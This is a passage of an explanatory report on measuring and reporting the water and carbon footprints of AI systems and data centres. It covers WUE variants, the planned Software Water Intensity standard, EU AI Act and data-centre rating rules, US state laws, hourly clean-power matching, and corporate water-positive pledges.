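The imagined data centre's WUE of 1.6 is based on water consumed on site. If that is 80 per cent of what the operator withdraws, a WUE based on withdrawal would be 2.0. Source WUE would be 7.6, because each kilowatt-hour of computing requires 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 5 litres each, which adds 6 litres to the on-site 1.6. An operator could publish any of the three as "WUE", and a reader who mistook 7.6 for the on-site figure and added off-site water would count the power plants' water twice.

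WUE is also the wrong metric for comparing AI models. If the chatbot's developer halved the energy used per response, the water used per response would also halve, but the building's WUE would stay at 1.6. A water standard for AI has to connect the building's WUE to the work the model does. ISO has marked its WUE standard for revision, but even a better version would provide only one of the inputs that an AI water standard needs.

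ISO/IEC TR 20226, *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), lists WUE, water use in the supply chain and SCI among the possible measurements but doesn't require any of them. Its suggestions for reducing impacts favor carbon, with separate headings for carbon-aware scheduling and carbon-aware pausing but none for water. A developer can use the report as a checklist but cannot prove anything by claiming to follow it.

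### Software Water Intensity

To fill the gap, the Green Software Foundation launched a project on 28 May 2026 to develop a water counterpart to SCI (*Software Water Intensity (SWI)*, 2026). Yi Ding of Purdue University, who co-developed the SCARF framework for stress-weighted water, leads the project. The foundation's *Introducing the Software Water Intensity (SWI) Project* describes a plan to write a general specification for all software first, then extensions for AI and hardware.

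The score will be a rate, like SCI, with water in place of carbon. The Green Software Foundation's *Measure the Water Footprint of Your Software* identifies three sources of water use: cooling, electricity generation and hardware manufacture. The working group has not yet decided how to account for electricity or how to include local water stress. Ding adds in the foundation's *Measuring Software's Water Footprint* that the group is considering whether to count consumption, withdrawal or both, and whether to measure scarcity with AWARE or the World Resources Institute's stress index.

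These decisions could change a score greatly. The table applies some of the options to the imagined chatbot's use, excluding training and hardware. It assumes that power plants withdraw the US average of 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour and that the basin has a stress ratio of 0.8 and an AWARE factor of 20. For simplicity, each weighting applies to all the water.

| What the score counts | Result per thousand tokens |
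|---|---|
| On-site consumption | 0.8 mL |
| On-site and off-site consumption | 3.8 mL |
| On-site and off-site withdrawal | 27 mL |
| On-site and off-site consumption × stress ratio | 3.0 mL |
| On-site and off-site consumption × AWARE factor | 76 "weighted" mL |

Ding argues that consumption and withdrawal measure different things, and that looking at only one can hide trade-offs between cooling technologies. Reporting them separately would be safest, because power plants with once-through cooling would probably dominate a combined score even though they return nearly all the water they take.

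Scarcity weighting is also hard to reconcile with the Foundation's aim that only a genuine reduction in water consumption should improve a score. If a developer moves the chatbot to a wetter basin, the weighted score falls even if the chatbot uses the same number of litres. The move may well be worthwhile, but it reduces likely harm, not consumption. Publishing the litres next to the weighted score would let readers see which had been reduced. The working group would also have to avoid SCARF's flaw of applying the data centre's local water stress to water consumed at distant power plants.

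Better data may be available before the specification is. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Water Handbook* (2026), launched in July, is a guide to finding and judging the inputs. It has four layers: on-site water, electricity, hardware and scarcity. The on-site layer is the most developed and includes examples from Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services reports, along with what each company leaves out. On-site water makes up about a fifth of the imagined chatbot's known water use.

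SCI for AI took 11 months from proposal to ratification. At the same pace, SWI would be ready in spring 2027, but it will probably take longer because SCI for AI could build on a finished formula. SWI's AI extension would come later still. SCI became an ISO standard after a joint committee adopted an existing industry text, according to ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification*. The Foundation hopes to take SWI to ISO too.

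### Should water stay optional?

The usual reason for starting with carbon is that energy data are easier to get. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), a roadmap by experts from ISO, ITU, IEEE (an international engineering association) and other organisations, suggests that a first assessment could be limited to greenhouse gases for this reason. But it also lists water consumption and withdrawal as indicators, and says that including water and materials "must be a priority" in the longer term.

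This argument has some merit. Many data-centre operators do not measure WUE, and a developer who rents computing may be unable to get the figure. A strict requirement could lead developers to report figures more precise than their data supports, or discourage small developers from publishing anything.

But the standards do not apply this reasoning consistently. The Green Software Foundation says accurate data on embodied carbon is very hard to obtain, yet SCI requires an estimate. ETSI accepts estimates of how many requests a model will answer in its lifetime, which may be the least certain number in the calculation. A standard could likewise accept a regional default for water, if the report labels it as a default.

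ETSI's more specific reason for caution about off-site water is that it depends on which power plants were running in the region at the time, and this information is not always available. A location-based carbon figure needs much the same information, so anyone who knows the fuel mix can estimate both footprints, though the water figure is less certain. That uncertainty is a good reason to publish off-site water as a range rather than leave it out, especially when it makes up most of the total.

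A stronger case for flexibility is that L.1801 covers every kind of AI, including software built into phones, refrigerators and cars. A small model that runs on a phone uses no cooling tower, and a compulsory water study could take more effort than its result is worth. That would justify exempting small or on-device systems, but L.1801 also makes the study optional for the operator of a large chatbot.

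Supporters of waiting can also point out that experts have not agreed on how to weight water for scarcity, and that a bad formula in an international standard would be hard to remove. This is a real risk for a single weighted score, but not for plain litres listed by location and month, which later researchers could weight as they chose.

However, ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2026), which summarises the results of a hackathon on AI's footprint, warns that underreporting of water and electronic waste hides AI's full impact. It recommends that AI footprint frameworks include water alongside carbon, with measures of water quality and stress. These recommendations go further than L.1801, perhaps partly because the report does not necessarily reflect the views of ITU's members.

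Developers can publish both figures without waiting for a new standard. In *Beyond Watts*, the Green Software Foundation's executive director suggests, without stating a formal position, that energy, carbon and water could share one functional unit, such as a completed task of an agreed quality. The imagined chatbot's label could then list 0.23 grams of CO2e and 3.8 millilitres of water per thousand tokens. For an agent, a completed task would be the better unit, because an agent that makes mistakes and retries may look efficient per token while its carbon and water footprints per task are several times larger.

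Two further standards could make water a compulsory category. IEEE is developing P7100, for measuring the environmental impacts of AI systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18287, informally called "Frugal AI". The roadmap tentatively scheduled both for 2026. ITU also plans guidance on scoring AI systems by their environmental impact, tentatively scheduled for 2027. If those scores use only the category that L.1801 makes compulsory, water use will not affect them.

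## What must AI providers and data centres report by law?

Standards for AI's footprint are mostly voluntary, but some laws require companies to provide figures. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models must document the models' energy consumption, and operators of larger data centres must report both energy and water use. These duties apply to different companies and are not linked, so a regulator who knows how much energy was used to train a model may not know how much water was used.

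### Energy use in the AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know this figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex does not mention water or carbon emissions.

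The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Developers who release a model under a genuine open-source licence are exempt, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

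Commission guidelines from 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model, so GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³, would just qualify. Under the same guidelines, a company that adapts another's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original's computing. The documented adaptations of Llama 3 all fall far below that threshold, so none of their makers would have to document anything, and the total for adapted models remains unknown.

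The Commission's July 2025 code of practice gives providers a standard form for this documentation. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a simple way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. The form has entries for training energy in megawatt-hours and the method used to determine it. A provider that cannot get essential data from its hardware or computing supplier can leave out the energy figure and describe what is missing.

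For the model's use, providers report on the form the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task instead of energy. Converting operations into kilowatt-hours requires knowing how efficient and how busy the chips are, and this step made an early estimate of GPT-3's training energy seven times too low. Running models accounts for most machine-learning computing, so the form gives the least information about the larger part of the footprint.

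It is hard to estimate water use from an energy figure without knowing the location. By the corrected calculation, training GPT-3 took 1,170 megawatt-hours of computing energy. At the rates for Microsoft's locations, this would use 2.2 million litres of water in Texas or 13.9 million in Washington state, on site and off site combined, but the energy entry on the form would be the same for both.

The public gets even less information, because the authorities must protect trade secrets in the documentation. The separate information that providers must give to companies building on their models does not have to include energy use. A council buying a chatbot therefore cannot use the Act to obtain an energy figure from its supplier. For the "high-risk" systems that the Act regulates most closely, such as software that screens job applicants, the documentation covers the computing resources used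 in development but not the energy or water.

In October 2025, a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, raised the missing energy data. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot force the Commission to make them. The Commission's 2026 study covers how to measure AI's energy use and whether to create a label for it. The AI Act already lets the Commission set a binding measurement method for Annex XI, which would at least make the energy entries comparable. Adding water would be harder, because Annex XI does not require it.

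### The European database of data centres

The reporting rules for data centres are more demanding. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators must send figures for the previous calendar year to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme, by 15 May each year, although the first deadline was in September 2024.

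Operators report total energy, computing energy, and all water entering the site for the data centre's functions, with drinking water listed separately. They also report how much waste heat others reuse and how much renewable energy they generate, contract for or claim through certificates. The database uses these figures to calculate PUE, WUE, and ratios for reused heat and renewable energy. Operators do not have to report greenhouse gas emissions.

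When an AI developer rents space or machines, the data centre's operator is responsible for reporting. The operator reports one total for the building and need not identify the AI workloads in it. The Commission can see the building data and request a model's documentation, but it could connect them only if it also knew where the developer trained the model and how much of the building the training used. The database would not cover training that took place outside the EU.

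The public can see only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The Commission weights the averages by energy use, which can hide a small site with very high water use. Suppose one site uses 10 per cent of a country's data-centre energy and has a WUE of 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, while the data centres that use the other 90 per cent have a WUE of 0.1. The national average is 0.24, so people living near that site can't tell from it that there is a problem. The database also breaks down the averages by size and type of data centre, but only for categories with at least three data centres.

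Many operators have not complied. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the roughly 770 data centres covered had reported their energy and water data in 2026. Totals from the database will understate consumption unless the Commission estimates the missing half. Averages could also be too favourable if operators with poor figures are less likely to report.

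### Labels from A to G

The next step is a public label for each site. The European Commission adopted the rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to examine the regulation. Either can stop the regulation by objecting, or extend the period by two months. If neither objects, the database must generate the first labels by 15 August 2027.

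CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* gives the adopted text's limits for the best and worst classes. These match the limits in the European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), which is the source for classes B to F below. The law firm Linklaters' summary of the July draft, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), says the scales had not changed since March.

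| Class | PUE | WUE (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 1.15 | Up to 0.1 |
| B | Over 1.15, up to 1.25 | Over 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | Over 1.25, up to 1.35 | Over 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | Over 1.35, up to 1.5 | Over 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | Over 1.5, up to 1.7 | Over 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | Over 1.7, up to 1.9 | Over 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | Over 1.9 | Over 1.0 |

The label puts energy and water grades side by side, so it would show the trade-off between the two cooling designs compared earlier. The evaporative design, with a PUE of 1.15 and a WUE of 0.9, would get an A for energy and an F for water. The dry design, with a PUE of 1.35 and a WUE of 0.05, would get a C for energy and an A for water.

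The evaporative design could also rate below F, because its WUE of 0.9 is based on the water it consumes, while the EU formula uses the water that enters the site. If a cooling tower evaporates 80 per cent of its intake, the site takes in 1.125 litres for every 0.9 it consumes, which puts it in class G. Operators therefore can't determine their class from a WUE based on consumption.

The 2024 formula counts all water, but the March draft counts only fresh water. A data centre that uses evaporative cooling and is supplied almost entirely with reclaimed waste water could therefore get an A for both energy and water, unless national law defines that water as fresh. Linklaters says the July draft left the formula unchanged, although its summary calls the quantity "total water input". Rewarding reclaimed water makes sense where it replaces drinking water, but users downstream may depend on the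 treated waste water that a town returns to a river.

#### What the label leaves out

The WUE class covers only on-site water. On a grid that consumes 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, within the range estimated for France, the dry design uses 2.75 litres in total per kilowatt-hour of computing and the evaporative design uses 3.2. On a Nordic grid at 29 litres, the dry design uses 39.2 litres and the evaporative design uses 34.3. The dry design gets the better water grade on both grids, even though it uses 14 per cent more water than the evaporative design on the Nordic one.

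The grade also does not account for water scarcity. In the Nordic example, the extra water comes largely from reservoirs in water-rich regions, so the harm may be slight. A C-rated site in a dry part of southern Spain could do more harm than an F-rated site in Finland. The March draft requires a document explaining how water stress affects the importance of WUE, but the same document accompanies every label, so it cannot describe a particular site's basin.

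Readers could use the location on the label to look up local water stress. The March draft makes this harder by replacing the municipality's code with one for a larger statistical region, which may contain several river basins. The label does name the data centre and its operator, so a determined reader can usually still find the exact site.

Neither grade shows the size of the footprint. The highest size category, "very large", begins at 10 megawatts, so a 12-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt AI campus could both fall into it and get a C for water. At a WUE of 0.3 and full load, the first would use 32 million litres a year and the second 1.3 billion. The local water utility would also need the peak daily demand, which is not on the label.

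The label in the March draft has no carbon grade and does not report emissions, though it does give the share of renewable energy from on-site generation, contracts and certificates. This is the reverse of most AI reporting, which gives a figure for carbon and treats water as optional. The building's PUE class is no substitute for a carbon grade, because a data centre that runs entirely on coal power can get an A if its energy overhead is low.

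### Objections from industry and campaigners

Industry's main complaint is that the rating scale is the same everywhere. Peters (2026), writing for the technology trade association CCIA Europe in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, objects to applying the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. The explanatory document may mention climate, but this does not change the grade.

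Whether to adjust for climate depends on what the grade is for. An engineer choosing equipment for an existing site in Seville needs to compare it with buildings in similar weather. Someone deciding whether to build in Seville or Helsinki needs to see the effect of the weather, which an adjusted grade would hide. CircleID reports that the Commission mainly intends the scheme for comparisons within a region. If so, an adjustment would change little.

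CCIA Europe also warns that operators may improve their water grade by choosing equipment that uses more energy and emits more carbon, as the dry design does. But the label shows both this trade-off and the reverse, where an operator lowers emissions by evaporating scarce water. The association overstates the scheme's effect when it says that it restricts evaporative cooling. An operator can keep using it and accept a poor grade, though customers or lenders may object.

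CircleID reports that Microsoft proposed a more lenient water scale during drafting, with the best class below 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour and the worst above 2.0. The adopted limits are 0.1 and 1.0. Google's worldwide figure of 1.15, used in its estimate for Gemini, would fall in the EU's worst class but well below the worst class under Microsoft's proposal. The adopted scale is better at separating efficient sites, since Microsoft's would give the same grade to sites using 0.05 and 0.25 litres. It is worse at separating the heaviest users, because sites at 1.1 and 5 both get a G.

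Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) points out that the label also leaves out how efficiently the computing equipment works. As a result, a data centre's grade can fall when it becomes more efficient. Suppose a data centre uses 10 units of energy for computing and 2 for overhead, so its PUE is 1.2 and its class is B. The operator installs servers that do the same work with 5 units, and overhead falls to 1.5. Total energy drops by almost half, but PUE rises to 1.3 and the class falls to C. WUE can rise in the same way if some of the water use is fixed. Linklaters says the Commission's first review, due by the end of 2028, may consider indicators for computing equipment and audits of part of the data.

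Campaigners have objected to two other features. The first is annual certificates for renewable electricity, which Mereu says would let a data centre powered by coal or gas at night present itself as green. The March draft had called for certificates from the same electricity market zone, matched to consumption in 15-minute periods, where such certificates were available. According to Linklaters, the July draft relaxed this for the basic indicator and moved time-matching to a separate indicator for new generating capacity.

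That criticism applies to the renewable share on the label but not to the A-to-G grades, which depend only on PUE and WUE, so buying certificates cannot improve them. The bigger weakness for carbon is that the label has no emissions grade.

The second objection concerns secrecy. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged members of the European Parliament to object to the scheme by 9 November because of Article 5(5), which makes site data confidential. The page calls the sites' environmental impact "completely secret", which is an exaggeration because public labels will show each site's grades. But residents would still not learn how much water or energy a data centre uses.

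The 2024 regulation cites operators' commercial interests as the reason for keeping data on individual sites confidential. This concern has some merit, since a competitor could use energy data to work out how much capacity a company has and how much of it is in use. Water totals reveal less, especially where an operator uses several cooling methods. The Energy Efficiency Directive, on which the regulation is based, requires member states to make operators publish information about their data centres, except what the law protects as confidential. Article 5(5) of the regulation treats every figure for an individual site in the database as commercially sensitive, whether or not its release would do any harm. A narrower rule could make annual water and energy totals public and keep details of the equipment private.

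### Will poor grades become illegal?

A data centre can be rated G in both categories and still operate. The Commission is considering minimum standards and is holding a public consultation on them until 14 December 2026. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), from an EU agency, says a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027. A supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal would come out before the study ends.

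Under the possible limits Mereu gives, existing data centres would need a PUE below 1.5 by 2030, and new ones would need a design PUE below 1.3 and a measured PUE below 1.4 within three years of opening. WUE would have to be no higher than 0.4 by 2030, and all energy would have to be renewable. Mereu expects the standards to bind operators from the second quarter of 2027, but the Commission only plans to make its proposal that quarter, and Parliament and Council would still have to agree on a law.

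In an existing building, the dry design would meet both the PUE and WUE limits, but the evaporative design would exceed the WUE limit. In a new building, the evaporative design would still exceed the WUE limit, and the dry design's PUE of 1.35 would also be too high. An operator would need a mix of the two, such as dry cooling for most of the year and evaporative cooling on the hottest days. That could meet both annual limits but still create high summer peaks in water use that strain local utilities.

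Such limits would also conflict with the Commission's aim to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (November 2026) reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to accelerate that expansion without new binding environmental commitments. Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the label, so it could have financial effects even without minimum standards.

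### Company-wide reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive applies to whole companies rather than individual buildings. Under a simplification agreed in December 2025, it covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, with separate rules for large groups based outside the EU. It therefore excludes many smaller data-centre operators and AI developers.

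Companies covered by the directive report under detailed standards, including one for climate and one for water. Under the climate standard, they report scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, calculating those from purchased electricity by both the location-based and the market-based method. The original 2023 version of the water standard covers the total water consumed in a company's own operations and the part consumed in areas at water risk. The simplification cut the number of required data points by more than half but kept climate and water as separate topics.

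Two limits weaken the water requirement. A company must report on water only if it judges the topic *material*, meaning important either for the company's effects on people and the environment or for its finances. An operator of large data centres that use evaporative cooling could hardly argue that water is immaterial, but an AI developer that rents all its computing might. The reported figure also covers only the company's own operations, so it leaves out water used at power plants, even though the same plants' emissions count under scope 2.

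California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must publish scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, following the GHG Protocol. The California Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline. Scope 3 matters for AI because it includes emissions from making chips and can include those from computing that a developer rents from someone else. The law does not require companies to report water use.

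Reports under both laws cover the whole company and need not separate AI from its other work.

### Water laws in American states

The United States has no general federal requirement for data centres to report their water use. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It put the rule on hold when opponents sued, and stopped defending it a year later. The rule covered emissions and climate risk but did not require a total for water use. A 2024 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have set up a voluntary reporting system for AI, but Congress did not pass it.

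States have more direct control because they issue water permits and set the rules for local planning. California's legislature passed AB 93 in 2025. The bill would have required new data centres to give their water supplier an estimate of their expected water use before applying for a business licence, and existing ones to report their annual use when renewing their licences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry without understanding their full effect.

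The objection is weaker for water than for many other operational details, because the supplier already meters the water it delivers. The bill's main benefit would have been the estimate before construction, when a town can still refuse the project or ask the developer to pay for new pipes. The bill would have helped residents less, because the figures would have gone to the supplier.

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, had a similar dispute. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required developers of very large sites to assess noise near homes and schools, and let local governments also ask for an assessment of effects on water.

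Under a 2025 Minnesota law, developers who expect a large data centre to use more than 100 million gallons (379 million litres) of water a year must have the state's natural resources department evaluate the plan before they apply for a water permit. The evaluation comes at the right time, but an annual threshold misses sites that use a lot of water on only a few days, such as the planned data centre in Wisconsin, which is expected to use 32 million litres a year.

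### Who reports what, and to whom

| Rule | Who must report | Energy or carbon | Water | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Known or estimated energy | Nothing | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU data-centre database | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Total and computing energy, renewable share | Water entering the site | Commission and member states; the public sees totals and averages |
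| EU data-centre label, if neither Parliament nor Council objects | No extra report; the database generates it | PUE class and energy sources | WUE class | The public, from August 2027 |
| EU company reporting | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover | Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, if material | Consumption in own operations, if material | The public, in the annual report |
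| California SB 253 | Companies active in the state with over $1 billion in revenue | Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026, scope 3 from 2027 | Nothing | The state and the public |
| Minnesota's 2025 law | Developers of large data centres expecting to use over 379 million litres a year | Nothing under the water provision | Planned use | The state's natural resources department, before the permit application |

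## Can clean-power purchases and water replenishment cancel a footprint?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought enough renewable electricity in 2025 to match all its consumption, although many of its data centres run on grids that burn gas. Google also plans to replenish more fresh water than it consumes. Clean-power purchases can offset carbon emissions under strict conditions, but replenishment offsets water consumption only within the same river basin.

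### How a data centre on a gas-burning grid reports low emissions

Electricity from a wind farm mixes with other electricity on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular building. Certificates record who may claim it. An issuing body creates one certificate for each megawatt-hour the wind farm generates, which can be sold separately from the electricity. Under market-based accounting, a company that buys and cancels a certificate may count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as wind power.

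A company can also sign a *power purchase agreement*, a contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years and usually with the certificates included. A developer can show this contract to a bank to help finance a new wind farm. Buying certificates from a dam that opened in 1970 mostly moves the claim to its clean power from one customer to another. Yet both purchases lower the buyer's market-based emissions equally.

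Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, a limited check of Alphabet's figures for 2025, breaks down the emissions from purchased energy by region.

| Region | Location-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Market-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
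| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| Total | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

Asia Pacific accounts for 15 per cent of the location-based total but two-thirds of the market-based total. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) explains that the company bought extra wind power in places like Europe to make up for the renewable energy it could not buy in Asia. The extra wind power counts towards the worldwide match of 100 per cent, but it does not lower the market-based figure for Asia.

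Google also tracks, hour by hour, the share of its electricity that is carbon-free on the local grid. That share was 66 per cent in 2024 and, ESG Dive reports, hardly changed in 2025. So "100 per cent renewable", "81 per cent lower emissions" and "about 66 per cent carbon-free" all describe Google's electricity in the same year.

Two customers can also claim the same wind power. If one company buys a wind farm's certificates and its neighbour uses the grid average, the neighbour's figure still includes that wind. Using a *residual mix* instead, the average of whatever electricity nobody has claimed, prevents this. But Alphabet states in its notes that comprehensive residual-mix factors exist only for Europe, and acknowledges that double counting may occur elsewhere. Most of its emissions from purchased energy are in North America.

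Power contracts also do not reduce most supply-chain emissions. Alphabet's scope 3 emissions were 15.9 million tonnes in 2025, more than five times its market-based scope 2 figure. Holder (2026) reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that Amazon, too, achieved this match while its emissions rose. In *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*, a post on a green-software consultancy's blog, Cruz (2026) calculates from company data that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each emit roughly 60 to 80 per cent more than they did around the time they made their climate pledges.

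### Matching by the hour

The GHG Protocol has been revising its scope 2 rules since 2022. Under its October 2025 consultation draft, the rules on hourly matching and plausible delivery would apply to large companies' market-based figures.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour, or 2,400 a day. Its operator buys the output of a solar farm that generates the same daily total in eight hours, at 300 megawatt-hours an hour. The local grid averages 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Under the draft, electricity without a matching certificate is counted using the emission factor of the residual mix or, where none exists, a fossil-fuel factor, here 500 grams.

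| Method | Solar power the operator can claim (MWh a day) | Reported emissions (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None | 960 |
| Market-based, yearly matching | 2,400 | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 800 | 800 |
| Market-based, solar farm on a grid that cannot deliver | 0 | 1,200 |

The last row is higher than the location-based figure because the fossil factor excludes all the clean power on the grid. A company with poorly matched contracts could therefore look worse under the new market-based method than under the grid average.

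The draft softens these rules. Smaller organisations could keep yearly matching, companies without hourly data could use standard consumption profiles, and a "legacy clause" would protect existing contracts. The draft also changes the location-based method, under which companies would use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and credible.

#### For and against

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Supporters of hourly matching argued that it would make accounts better reflect when and where companies use electricity, and would steer money towards new clean capacity. Some wanted to go further and allow claims only from newer projects. Stone reports in *'No longer fit for purpose'* that a group of 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets also urged the GHG Protocol to update its guidance.

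Many opponents replied that the market-based method is meant to record what a company buys, so it needs no physical link between the power plant and the user. They also feared that cost and paperwork would drive buyers out of the voluntary market, leaving less money for clean power. Apple, Amazon and the equipment maker Schneider Electric made a similar argument, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol That Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*. A coalition of 66 organisations asked for hourly matching to be optional (Morrison, 2026, *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions Hourly Matching*).

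Much of the disagreement is about how to count the solar farm's surplus. At midday the farm generates 200 megawatts more than the data centre uses. If gas plants on that grid are still running, each surplus megawatt-hour replaces as much gas as a matched one, and a rule that ignores the surplus undervalues the purchase. If the grid already has more solar power than it can use, the surplus replaces almost nothing, and the operator would do more good by paying for batteries or night-time wind. Hourly matching gives a better signal on the second kind of grid, which will become more common as solar power spreads.

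A third camp would count tonnes of emissions avoided instead of megawatt-hours bought. On the life-cycle factors used earlier, a new wind farm avoids about 810 grams per kilowatt-hour if it replaces coal and about 480 if it replaces gas. This "consequential" approach would therefore reward a company for building on a coal-heavy grid, even if it has no data centre there. Gavin McCormick, who directs the non-profit WattTime, calls such options "cheap but more impactful" in Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. However, an accountant must estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the saving is zero if someone would have built the wind farm anyway.

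#### Where the revision stands

According to Trellis, 22 per cent of respondents but only 12 per cent of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. *Hourly Matching* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) puts the share with low or no support at 70 per cent. These percentages show how hard the rule would be to introduce. They are a poor test of its merits, though, because companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, and many companies would have to report higher emissions under the rule. Non-profits and academics split about evenly.

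In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how purchases cut emissions. The group planned to meet in September to look for a compromise. The scope 2 rules will become part of a wider standard written with ISO. According to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, the first draft of that standard is expected in the second quarter of 2027, and the standard is expected to take effect in 2028. Until then, the 2015 guidance applies, and companies may still match clean-power purchases to their electricity use on a yearly basis.

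Some companies may have to publish hourly data sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). This is a sensible compromise, since readers could see any hourly gap even if a company still claimed a full yearly match.

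### What "water positive" means

A company that promises to be *water positive* plans to replenish more water than it consumes, usually by 2030. It does this by paying for projects such as restoring wetlands, repairing leaking pipes, feeding rainwater into aquifers or helping farmers irrigate more efficiently.

Most large companies measure the results by *volumetric water benefit accounting*, a method that the World Resources Institute and partners published in 2019. The accountant compares a year with the project to an estimate of the same year without it:

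- Credit = (volume with the project − volume without it) × the company's share of the cost

Depending on the project, the credited volume can be extra water that soaks into an aquifer, polluted water that a wetland cleans, or a cut in what a farmer withdraws. The company can usually claim the credit each year the project keeps working.

Suppose a farmer withdraws 1,000 million litres a year from a river. The crops consume 600 million, and the other 400 million seep back into the aquifer. A company pays half the cost of better irrigation, and withdrawal falls to 700 million litres, so the company earns a credit for half the reduction, or 150 million litres. But the crops still consume 600 million litres, and only 100 million return to the aquifer. The river carries more water between the farm's intake and the point where the seepage used to rejoin it, which may help fish, but the basin has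 gained no water. If the company's data centre evaporates 150 million litres in the same basin, the company's net figure is zero even though the basin has lost 150 million litres. Repairing a leaking pipe can create the same problem, because some leaks refill the groundwater.

#### What the companies report

Google has pledged to replenish 120 per cent of the fresh water it consumes. In 2025 it replenished 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres), or 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption, through 165 projects in 97 watersheds. Reaching 120 per cent at the 2025 level of consumption would take about 11.9 billion gallons a year, about 50 per cent more than the projects now deliver, and consumption is still rising. According to ESG Dive, Google described keeping up with its growth as "an increasingly complex task". The company repeated its aim of replenishing more than it consumes in November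 2026, and *Google's water stewardship commitments for local communities* (Koley and Townsend, 2026) set out the plans.

The percentage also depends on what Google counts as its own water use. If it included the 136 to 191 billion litres that power plants probably consumed to generate its electricity, the replenished share would fall to between 13 and 16 per cent.

The other three companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Amazon's pledge covers its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, which reported that it was 53 per cent of the way to being water positive in 2024. Meta aims to restore twice the water it consumes in areas of high water stress and an equal amount in areas of medium stress.

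Microsoft has reported the water benefit its replenishment projects should provide over their whole lives. For the year to June 2023, it reported a lifetime benefit of about 62 million cubic metres, and it consumed 7.8 million cubic metres in that year alone. If the projects last ten years, they provide an average of 6.2 million cubic metres a year, which is less than the company consumed.

### Is a litre like a tonne?

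Water pledges borrow their logic from the *carbon offset*, a credit for one tonne of CO2e that someone else avoided or removed in return for payment. A company that emits a tonne in Virginia can pay a landfill in Brazil to capture a tonne's worth of methane. Because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, the warming effect is about the same as if the company had not emitted, provided that:

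- the landfill really captured the gas
- it would not have done so without the payment, so the saving is *additional*
- the saving lasts
- nobody else claims it

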